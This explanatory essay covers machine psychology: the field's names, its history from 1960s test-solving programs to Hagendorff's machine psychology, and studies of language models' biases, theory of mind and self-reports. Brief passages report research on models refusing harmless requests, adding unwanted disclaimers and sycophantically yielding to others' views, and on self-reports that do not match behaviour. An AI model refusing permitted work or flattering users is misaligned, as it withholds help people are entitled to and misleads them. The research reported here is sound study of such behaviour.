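# Machine psychology: what the field is called, what it covers, and how diagnosing a model differs from benchmarking it

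## What does it mean to assess an AI system psychologically?

Since about 2022, researchers have been giving AI systems the experiments and questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher may ask a model to rate how well the statement "I am easily upset" describes it, or may give it a short story about a mislabeled bag and ask what a character believes. The researcher mainly uses the answers to infer broader properties, such as emotional stability from the rating and the ability to keep track of other people's beliefs from the story.

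The practice of assessing AI systems psychologically has no settled name. "Machine behavior", "machine psychology" and "AI psychometrics" are all in use, and people don't always mean the same thing by them. It is also unsettled how much the practice differs from benchmarking, the usual way of testing AI, in which models answer a fixed set of questions and get a score. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *Machine Psychology* (2024) that benchmarks serve to compare models and improve their performance, while psychological experiments serve to understand their behavior.

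Researchers can assess a model psychologically without assuming that it has a mind. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, applies psychological terms to systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about any experience behind them.

### How a language model answers

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Given some text, it computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. The user's input is called the prompt, and in a psychological test it typically contains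 the question and an instruction on how to reply.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Answers often vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced the main cause to the way servers handle many users at once. Computers round numbers off, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions. Because batch size depends on how busy the server is, a person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the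 service.

Rewording a question has a larger effect than repeating it in the same words. The probabilities depend on every token in the prompt, so a reworded question is a new input even when its meaning stays the same. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, two answers by the small open model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

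Stronger models may respond more consistently when a prompt is reworded. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement across rewordings of a clinical task for Gemini 3 Pro (0.964, where 1 is complete agreement) and GPT-5 (0.947), while weaker open models' answers changed a good deal. It is unclear whether this consistency carries over to personality questionnaires. For now, Hagendorff and colleagues' advice to test many versions of a task still seems sound, because the result from a single prompt may be an accident of phrasing.

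### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the terms come from psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological properties and checking whether the measurements are trustworthy. It has its own statistical tools, such as factor analysis and item response theory, but readers can understand the basic ideas without statistics.

| Term | Meaning | With a person | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | A property that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from a range of behavior | Agreeableness, as it shows in how someone treats others | Guardedness, as it shows in how often a model hedges or refuses |
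| Item | A single question or task in a test | Rating "I am easily upset" from 1 to 5 | The same statement in a prompt, with an instruction to reply with a number |
| Inventory | A standardized questionnaire, usually of statements to rate | Filling in the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory, a personality test | A program that puts the 44 statements to a model one at a time |
| Reliability | How consistent a test's results are across repetitions, wordings and items | Much the same extraversion score in March and in May | Much the same score in thirty runs, and after rewording |
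| Validity | How far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct | People who score as conscientious do meet more deadlines | Models that score as cautious do refuse more doubtful requests |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems | The nearest thing is a school exam that ranks pupils by marks | GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which models compete for the highest share correct |

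Validity is the hardest of these to pin down, and Shepard (2016) describes a century of disagreement over it. She treats as the consensus the definition in the *Standards* of the American educational and psychological testing associations: "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Validity in this sense applies to an interpretation of the scores, not to the questionnaire itself. An inventory supported by decades of evidence from people therefore has no such evidence behind it when first used on models.

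A test can also be very reliable without being valid. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviors particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models thirty times. The answers fell into five traits, including guardedness and verbosity, and the test was excellent by the usual standards. Every trait scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on an index of how well the items for one trait agree with each other.

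Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' replies to everyday requests. The models' questionnaire scores and the human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not simply guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored as far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed some agreement (0.40), and its margin of error included zero. The questionnaire gave consistent results, but it apparently did not measure how the models behave.

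### Asking the model and experimenting on it

Contreras's questionnaire relies on self-report, which is what a subject says about itself. Much of the appeal of self-report is that it is easy to collect. It also has some credibility with people, because a person who rates "I am easily upset" can remember being upset. A model in a fresh conversation has no such memories. Its rating is predicted text, like the rest of its output, and Contreras suggests that training may change how a model describes itself without changing its behavior to match.

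One objection is that broad personality traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing 11 models with two kinds of statement. Some were broad Big Five statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and others were intentions for a specific task, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game. The Big Five statements predicted almost nothing. The specific statements did predict behavior in tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the views of others) when the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation. Their average correlation with behavior was 0.40, which is within the range found in people.

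The models differed widely, though, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a fourth task, which tested for implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes was associated with more stereotyped answers.

When a model rates itself and does the task in the same conversation, its ratings are part of the prompt for the task, so its behavior may match them because it is continuing in line with text it has already produced. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the task to a separate conversation. The match collapsed for sycophancy but partly survived for honesty and implicit bias. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behavior poorly across 25 models, even though its test scenarios came directly from the questionnaire statements. Self-reports have some value, but they need checking against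 behavior each time. Hagendorff and colleagues would treat a self-report score as describing a model only under a certain prompt.

In a behavioral experiment, the researcher doesn't ask the model about itself but varies the conditions so that different explanations predict different responses. The model should answer one way if it has the property being tested and another way if it is relying on something else. Diagnosis here means working back from the pattern of answers to the property or strategy that produced it, as a mechanic diagnoses a fault, and does not imply illness.

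One example is the popcorn story, which tests theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn, but she cannot see inside. The model has to predict what she thinks is in the bag. The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5, then a leading model, gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. He took results of this kind as evidence that such models had acquired theory of mind. But psychologists have used stories of this type for decades, and the training data of language models contain many of them, a problem known as contamination. A model might have learned only that such stories end with the word on the label. Both explanations predict the same answer on the original story.

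In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that the two explanations predicted different answers. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. These results fit the second explanation much better than the first. Ullman also corrected an earlier version of the paper, in which an accidental double space in one variant's prompt had changed the model's answer from popcorn to chocolate, a kind of error that rarely matters when testing people.

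Failures are harder to interpret. A model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the construct, just as people make slips in arithmetic they know how to do. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story step by step to see where models went wrong. The models often did not infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes what is in it. That is a gap in common sense about containers, so it leaves open whether the models can reason about beliefs.

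GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models solve the classic versions of these tasks, but success raises the same problem. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared stories about a person with an outdated belief with two close parallels that involve no mind. One was a photograph of a scene that has since changed, and the other was code in which a copied list keeps its old contents after the original changes. Unlike the usual psychological experiment, the study also looked inside the model, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model used largely the same components to register the mismatch in all three cases. Adding the internal signal for "out of date" from the photograph stories to the belief stories shifted the model's answers about as strongly as adding the signal from the belief stories themselves. Transfer in some other directions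 was much weaker, and the paper does not rule out some further processing specific to beliefs. Still, a model may answer correctly about Sam without using a mechanism specific to understanding people.

### The model as subject and the model as stand-in

The researchers in all the studies above want to learn about the model, but others give models psychological tests to learn about people. They describe a survey respondent in the prompt and have the model answer as that person might, hoping to save the cost of surveying real people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) belongs to this line of work. It measures success by how closely the model resembles people, and according to its full title, prompts that bring a model closer to individual respondents can give a worse picture of the population. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash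 answered almost identically across ten runs, but here too reliability is not enough, because a model can answer consistently and still differ from the people it stands in for.

Some psychologists doubt that language models can substitute for human participants at all. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly changed a question's meaning, and found that models and people then gave notably different answers. This held even for CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on human responses from psychological studies. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to check a model against human data for every new application.

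Machine psychology, as Hagendorff and colleagues describe it, treats models as participants in psychology experiments to find patterns in how they behave and reason. The disputed names refer to the study of the model itself. Models can also act as the examiner, for instance by estimating someone's personality from their writing. Ye and colleagues leave such work out of their review because the person is the one being tested.

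The procedure alone does not always show whether a study is about the model itself or uses the model to simulate people. Researchers who study models also put invented personas into their prompts, to see how much the answers change, and someone simulating a survey might send exactly the same text. If the answers differ from those of real people, the simulation has failed, but a researcher studying the model can report the difference as a finding.

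## What was the practice called before language models?

Computer programs were solving problems from intelligence tests by the early 1960s, long before anyone spoke of machine psychology. For decades, the people who tested these programs had usually built them, and they treated a test mainly as a goal to reach. The wider study of how finished AI systems behave got the name "machine behavior" only in the late 2010s.

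### Programs built to pass tests

Thomas Evans, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved a type of puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows figures A, B and C and five possible answers, and the solver must pick the one that relates to C as B relates to A. Evans explained in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964) that he chose these puzzles partly because college admission tests used them as a measure of intelligence.

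In one puzzle, figure A was a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it. Figure B had no dot, and the rectangle stood to the left of the triangle. Figure C was a dot above another shape with a Z inside it. Evans entered the lines of each figure by hand, as coordinates. The first half of ANALOGY split the figures into parts, worked out relations such as "inside" and "above", and checked which parts matched after turning, resizing or reflecting. The second half wrote rules that turned A into B, then loosened each rule just enough to turn C into exactly one of the answers. Of the rules that remained, it chose the one that lost the least detail. Here the rule was to remove the dot and move the inner shape out to the left, so the answer was the Z to the left of the other shape.

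Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 puzzles in a typical test. The median ninth grader solved 17, and the median twelfth grader solved 20. Evans attached little importance to the comparison, and thought the program might be most useful as a model for building parts of other problem-solving programs. He also didn't need the score to learn how ANALOGY reasoned, because he had written the method.

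Allen Newell, a founder of AI research who also worked in psychology, wanted test-taking programs for another reason. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he complained that experimental psychology was collecting excellent findings that did not combine into an account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or disputes, such as nature versus nurture, which he thought experiments only made less clear. One remedy he proposed was a single program that could follow the instructions for many different experiments. Another version was a program that could take a whole intelligence test, such as the WAIS, a widely used IQ test for adults. The program would be a model of the human mind, and the variety of tasks would force psychologists to fit their separate theories together.

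Newell's advice about experiments on people comes closer to what later researchers mean by diagnosing a model. He told experimenters to find out which method a subject uses for a task, and never to average over different methods. One of his examples was a study of how quickly people can tell how many dots they see. Each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When the experimenter kept only one person's trials, and only those without eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. The first figure was an average over different ways of doing the task. A language model's average score can hide a mixture of strategies in the same way.

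Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) named the approach "psychometric AI" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*. They first defined an intelligent agent as one that excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence, then added tests of creativity, mechanical ability and other mental powers, including one that asks for unusual uses of a tin can. Psychometric AI was the field that would build machines able to do at least solidly on all of these tests, and they thought AI as a whole was, or largely ought to be, that field.

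Bringsjord and Schimanski's own machine, PERI, was a robot with a camera and a gripper. It could solve the block-design part of the WAIS, in which the test-taker arranges colored blocks to match a pattern. PERI worked out any such arrangement in under a second and then assembled it. Newell had wanted a program that explained human thought, but Bringsjord and Schimanski said they had not designed PERI to think as people do.

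Bringsjord and Schimanski thought tests made good engineering goals. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, seemed to them too ambitious to guide anyone's work. Psychometrics offered many smaller challenges that psychologists had already validated. Bringsjord and Schimanski also expected that a machine able to pass these tests could do much else.

A much simpler program from the same year, by Sanghi and Dowe, gave reason to doubt this. It had fewer than 1,000 lines of code, recognized familiar types of IQ question, and ran a separate routine for each. Hernández-Orallo's survey of AI testing, *AI Evaluation* (2014), gives the program's scores on twelve tests, which ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged about 96, inside the normal human range. Sanghi and Dowe stressed that their program was not intelligent. A person's score of 96 is evidence of a general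 ability that also shows in other tasks, but the program's score was evidence only that the programmers had seen similar questions.

Legg and Hutter, in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), argued that IQ tests rely on assumptions about the test-taker that hold for people but may fail for computers. A computer could be just a collection of routines for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on. Bringsjord, in *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), attributed the problem to narrow tests. The WAIS also includes conversational questions, such as why car tires are made of rubber rather than plastic. A programmer can't easily prepare a separate routine for every question of that kind, so a broad test answers part of the objection. But we would still need evidence from machines to show that passing even a broad test means the same thing for them as it does for people.

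Psychometric AI used psychological tests, but its aim was close to that of benchmarking. Hernández-Orallo calls it a new roadmap for AI and "not an evaluation methodology", because its supporters did not adapt the tests to learn more about machines. Ye and colleagues compare the early test-taking programs to modern benchmarks built around fixed tasks. Psychometric AI can be confused with "AI psychometrics", a term that *AI Psychometrics* (2026) uses for applying psychometric methods to understand AI systems. The paper treats psychometric AI as a separate idea about how to build such systems.

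### Testing for tasks and testing for abilities

In 2014, Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation, which anticipated much of the later argument about benchmarks. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, such as translating or playing chess. Ability-oriented evaluation measures abilities the system can use on jobs it was not built for, such as reasoning or learning from examples. He thought task-oriented evaluation suited specialized systems, whose pictures he stamped "Warning! Intelligence NOT included" in a lecture that year. He thought ability-oriented evaluation suited general systems, such as household assistants that have to handle whatever their owners ask.

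He wrote the usual benchmark score as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected result on that task. Suppose a benchmark gives arithmetic a weight of 0.7 and word puzzles a weight of 0.3. A system that gets 90% of the arithmetic and 20% of the puzzles right scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that gets 60% of the arithmetic and 90% of the puzzles right also scores 0.69, though the two would be useful for different things. The score also depends on the weights, and Hernández-Orallo complained that researchers often chose the datasets used to test their own programs.

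In his account, an ability is a property that helps a system do well across a range of tasks. A system that lacks it does worse, but having it may not be enough. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability and other things. He used the psychometric terms "instruments" for tasks and "constructs" for the abilities they measure. He also distinguished having an ability from performing it on demand. A program that wins a planning competition may still be unable to recognize when another problem calls for planning.

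Ability tests also had problems. In one experiment that Hernández-Orallo describes, researchers gave the same test to people and to a program using Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. The results were consistent within each group but did not show the actual difference between people and the program. He attributed this at least partly to the test's limits, since it used simple patterns and left out social behavior. In the longer term, he hoped for "universal psychometrics", a set of methods for measuring people, animals and machines in common terms, and he later worked on general scales for AI.

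*Just aware enough* (2026), on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, still uses the distinction between tasks and abilities to argue that success on isolated tasks is too little evidence of how a system will cope when conditions change. This distinction isn't quite the same as the later one between benchmarking and diagnosis. Hernández-Orallo treated an ability as performance over a broad class of tasks, so he saw the difference between a task and an ability as one of degree and used the same formula for both. He also wanted ability tests to show whether today's AI systems are more intelligent than older ones, which means comparing scores, even if the scores stand for something more general. Hagendorff and colleagues, by contrast, want psychological experiments to explain behavior.

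### Machine behavior

Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, came to the subject from outside the testing tradition. Rahwan had studied moral choices for self-driving cars, such as whether to swerve away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a cyclist. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that he got the idea while thinking about his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behavior. Rahwan wondered why Couzin wasn't studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied AI algorithms.

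The result was *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a new field. Its 23 authors included Couzin, along with economists, psychologists and computer scientists. They traced the idea to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had asked in 1969 whether there could be a science of artificial objects as there is of natural ones. They wanted to study intelligent machines, a term they applied to both simple and complex algorithms, as "a new class of actors" with their own patterns of behavior. Most of their examples were systems that ranked news, set prices, scored loan applicants or drove cars.

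They gave three reasons for the new field. Algorithms had spread into nearly every part of life, including policing and dating. Many had also become too complex to understand from their code, and companies often kept the code and training data secret. Together, these two facts made it hard to predict the algorithms' good and bad effects on people and society.

Rahwan and colleagues also complained that the scientists who studied AI systems were mostly the ones who built them. Builders tend to check whether a system does its intended job, often against a benchmark, and few are trained to study behavior. In an earlier essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, Rahwan and Cebrian compared this to leaving all research on human behavior, from social norms to the stock market, to physiologists. Rahwan gave Quanta the example of a self-driving car that kills far fewer of its passengers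 than other makes but twice as many pedestrians. It might pass every performance test, and only someone studying its behavior on the road would notice the pedestrian deaths. Rahwan and colleagues admitted that outsiders have weaknesses too. Behavioral scientists often can't judge whether an AI technique suits a problem, and anyone who investigates a company's algorithm with fake accounts may break its terms of service and end up in court.

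#### Four questions about a behavior

Rahwan and colleagues took their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behavior. Tinbergen held that a behavior needs four complementary kinds of explanation. For instance, a bird sings as it does both because it learned the song and because of the history of its species. Rahwan and colleagues applied the same four kinds of explanation to machines, using driverless cars as an example for each.

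| Question | About an animal | About a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers and produces the behavior? | The way it changes lanes depends on its driving algorithm, the resolution of its sensors and the response of its steering |
| Development | How did this individual acquire the behavior? | Its driving changes as engineers revise the software, change the hardware and send out upgrades |
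| Function | How does the behavior help the animal survive and reproduce? | A car that puts its own passengers' safety first may sell better, which gives makers a reason to keep that behavior |
| Evolution | How did the behavior arise over the history of the species? | Companies can share code for detecting objects, so new cars inherit choices that engineers made for earlier ones |

The comparison with animals is weakest for evolution. Animals inherit from two parents, but a software update can copy one change to millions of cars at once, and a patent can stop a useful trait from spreading. Function also differs, because a machine's success depends on the people and companies that use it. A social media site may show people only views they already hold because that keeps them there, and a competitor that doesn't may go out of business.

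Rahwan and colleagues thought computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution. Much of the later work on language models is also about mechanism. For instance, when Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent, he was testing which strategy produced the model's answer.

#### From single machines to societies

The four questions apply at three levels. At the level of single machines, researchers can compare one machine across conditions or several machines under the same conditions. They might check whether an algorithm that predicts reoffending for parole decisions behaves oddly on data unlike its training data, or place the same advertisements on several platforms and compare the results. Rahwan and colleagues briefly mention techniques from psychology at this level, and most psychological tests of language models also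 belong here.

Groups of machines can behave in ways that no single machine does. Trading algorithms react to each other faster than human traders can, and their interactions have contributed to flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. The third level covers people and machines together, and the authors considered it among the most important and the hardest to study. People use algorithms to make decisions, and the records of those decisions then train the same algorithms, so people and algorithms keep changing each other. In laboratory experiments, adding simple bots to a group of people could help them coordinate.

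#### Why "behavior"

Rahwan told Quanta that he liked the word "behavior" because it stresses what people can observe about a machine over what they can't. This fits systems whose code is secret or too complex to read. It also sets his proposal apart from psychometrics, which uses observations to infer hidden properties such as agreeableness. But he and his colleagues also included mechanism as one of the field's four questions, and they called for more work on understanding what happens inside machine learning systems.

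The word "behavior" doesn't imply intelligence or free will either. Rahwan noted that biologists study the behavior of ants and single-celled organisms. By his standard, even a washing machine has behavior, but it isn't interesting because engineers can predict nearly everything the machine will do from its design. A very simple program that reposts messages can be more interesting, since its effects depend on how people and other programs react.

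Some researchers dislike this way of talking. Rahwan mentioned the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who objects to describing machines as having agency because it can take responsibility away from the people behind them. Rahwan and colleagues agreed that those people remain responsible, but wrote that studying machине behavior is still useful, just as it helps to study how dogs behave even though an owner has to answer for a dog's bite. They also warned against treating machines too much like people or animals, because machine intelligence may turn out to be quite different, even alien.

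Rahwan thought he and his colleagues had named a field more than invented one, and he hoped the name would make other scientists take the field seriously.

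## What is machine psychology, and how did its definition change?

Thilo Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, proposed the name "machine psychology" in March 2023 for work that had already begun. In August 2024 he published a new version of the same paper with seven co-authors. The first version covered almost any psychological test a model could answer, including personality questionnaires, while the second focused on controlled experiments. Early work on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows why the controls matter.

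### GPT-3 takes the classic tests

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) started by testing GPT-3 on 12 short written scenarios, most of them from well-known experiments. One describes Linda, who is outspoken, bright and politically active. The participant has to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people tend to choose it, and so did GPT-3. It answered six of the 12 scenarios correctly, and its six mistakes were all ones people commonly make.

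Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 thought like a person. The scenarios were well known and had probably appeared in its training data, so they altered several. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must pick the cards that would test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7, which most people fail to do. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it incorrectly picked A and K. Another scenario described a city where 15% of the cabs were blue and 85% were green, so none were black. GPT-3 still gave a 20% probability that a cab in an accident was black.

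They then used tasks that a program wrote out trial by trial, which GPT-3 was less likely to have memorized. In one, the participant chooses between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time, and the aliens there hand over treasure or junk. If a ship flies to the other planet and the participant finds treasure, someone who just repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while someone who has worked out how the ships behave will switch, because the other ship is more likely to return to that planet. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice, which fits planning better than habit.

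GPT-3 did worse on a causal reasoning task about wine casks. Binz and Schulz showed it records of which casks contained substances A, B and C. They told it either that A produces both B and C, or that B produces A, which in turn produces C. GPT-3 then had to predict how many new casks would contain C if someone added B by hand. Adding B should make C more common only in the second case. GPT-3 got the first case right but made identical predictions in the second, so Binz and Schulz judged that its correct answers were probably accidental. Testing only the first case would have made GPT-3 appear capable of causal reasoning.

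Its other results were mixed. Across more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 beat chance but did worse than people. It showed three of six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, such as preferring a guaranteed payoff to a risky one worth slightly more on average. In a game where players learn by trial which of two options pays better, it lost less than people overall. But unlike people, it did not deliberately try the less familiar option when it had enough turns left to benefit from what it learned.

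Binz and Schulz compared their work to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that sixteen leading academics declared in 1904 could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst eventually proved that Hans was reacting to the people watching him. Scoring Hans's answers could not have revealed this, because the answers were correct.

### The 2023 proposal

Hagendorff introduced machine psychology in 2023 as an umbrella term for studies that treat language models as participants in experiments designed for people. He hoped such studies would find emergent abilities that most language benchmarks would miss. Emergent abilities are those that appear in larger models without anyone having planned them.

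Hagendorff's studies also fit under machine behavior, but he wanted a separate name mainly because language models take instructions and reply in ordinary language. Researchers can therefore give them many psychological tests with little change. Rahwan and colleagues had mostly written about systems such as pricing algorithms and driverless cars, and a pricing algorithm cannot answer a written question like the Linda problem. Tests that require a body or personal memories are harder to adapt to language models.

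Hagendorff described his approach as behaviorist, meaning that researchers would look for regular relations between prompts and answers without examining the network that produced them. In psychology, B. F. Skinner and other behaviorists explained what animals and people do by their circumstances and the consequences of their actions, and distrusted explanations that appealed to the mind. Hagendorff's version was looser, because many of the tests he wanted to borrow measure creativity, personality or intelligence, which a strict behaviorist would not have accepted as explanations.

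He divided the field into ten areas: social, group, moral and clinical psychology, and the study of decision-making, learning, development, intelligence, creativity and personality. He accepted both questionnaires and experiments as evidence, so giving a model a personality inventory counted as machine psychology, as did giving it the card puzzle.

Another paper called *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) already used the name for a research program to build general AI by combining operant conditioning, or learning from the consequences of one's actions, with a reasoning system called NARS. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* (Johansson and Hammer, 2026) reviews experiments in which NARS first learns from feedback which symbol to choose and later learns relations between symbols, such as "same" and "opposite".

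### Biases that came and went

Later in 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski showed how quickly a finding about models can go out of date in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They tested ten OpenAI models and 455 people on questions with a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. "100 minutes" comes to mind easily, but the answer is 5 minutes.

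The oldest models rarely gave the tempting answer, because they barely understood the questions. GPT-3 understood them well enough to fall for the trick, more often than people did. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. These are the results on 150 mathematical questions:

| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
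| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only the shortest possible answer, and it still got 88% right.

By 2024, many of the biases that researchers had reported in GPT-3 had largely disappeared in newer models, at least on the classic tests. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports the same for the latest commercial models. Broader tests give more mixed results. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers eight biases in 45 models, with more than 2.8 million responses. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes a survey of eight biases across many models in which 18 to 57% of responses went in the biased direction. It also cites earlier research which found that training a model to follow instructions can create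 biases that the original model lacked.

Binz and Schulz's results are therefore best read as facts about GPT-3 in 2022. But their method is still useful, because researchers can use the second wine-cask story to check whether a new model's correct answers come from causal reasoning.

### The 2024 rewrite

Hagendorff's new co-authors, who included Binz and Schulz, came from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Technical University of Munich. The rewritten paper replaced the ten subfields with four research areas.

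The first is heuristics and biases, which covers the Linda problem and the widget question. The second, social interaction, includes theory of mind, as in the popcorn story, and how models behave in games with other players. The third, language, borrows from experiments on how people process sentences. For example, a model that relied only on neighboring words might write "the keys to the cabinet is", because "cabinet" is singular. The fourth, learning, covers how a model picks up a task from the examples in its prompt. Personality, creativity and clinical psychology no longer had areas of their own.

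Hagendorff and colleagues also came to distrust self-report, which the first version had accepted, and to prefer experiments that start from a hypothesis and include control conditions. In 2023, a study counted as machine psychology if it gave a model a test from psychology. By the 2024 standard, the researcher should also have an idea of what might be producing the answers and a way to test that idea, which a personality inventory does not provide by itself. Hagendorff and colleagues also used this standard to distinguish their field from benchmarking.

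The rewrite moved machine psychology away from behaviorism and closer to cognitive psychology, which uses behavior to infer the processes behind it. In the spaceship task, for example, a player can reach treasure through either habit or planning, and the researcher examines the player's choices to find out which one the player is using.

Researchers can also look inside the network, and Hagendorff and colleagues see this as complementary to inferring a process from behavior. Outsiders can run behavioral experiments on commercial models whose internals are secret, and the results describe what a model does as a whole, which is hard to work out from the billions of numbers inside it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes a related case from the interpretability side, arguing that methods for matching parts of a network to everyday psychological categories, such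 as beliefs, are too fragile alone and need severe tests of behavior in many contexts. Sahin and colleagues' work on outdated beliefs combined the two approaches.

### Rules for experiments

Both versions of the paper give rules for testing models, and the early experiments show what each rule is meant to prevent.

Researchers should write new questions so that a model can't repeat an answer from its training data. Earlier studies had copied three questions word for word from the cognitive reflection test, the source of the widget question. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 200 new questions, 50 for each of four types. New wording rules out a memorized answer, but the model may still have learned the trick behind a type of question. GPT-3 initially got 2% of the widget-type questions right. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 92% right, probably because it could answer by repeating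 the duration in the question.

A test with three questions allows only four possible scores, from zero to three, which are too few to compare models or to tell a tendency from chance. Researchers should also vary the wording of the prompt around each question.

Models can also favor an answer because of its position or because a word has appeared often in the prompt, so researchers should change the order of the options and check whether the model still picks the same one. GPT-3's answer to the card puzzle changed when the order did. In the game with two options, it tended to choose the one it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz thought this came partly from its training to predict text, in which recent phrases are likely to recur.

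A good control can also rule out ignorance as the cause of an error. Some of the questions that Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote contained a false assumption, like the question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when the Ark was Noah's. If a model accepted the false assumption, the researchers asked about the relevant fact in a new conversation. They counted the model as having fallen for the trick only if it answered this second question correctly.

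Other researchers have since worked on common standards. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) lists what researchers should report when they use language models, to make such studies more transparent, reproducible and ethically accountable.

### Can a model have intuitions?

Even with good controls, researchers still have to decide which words to use for what they find. Hagendorff defended psychological terms by distinguishing thin from thick description. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the distinction with two boys who each rapidly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A thin description covers only the eyelid's movement and is the same for both boys, while a thick description identifies one of the movements as a wink.

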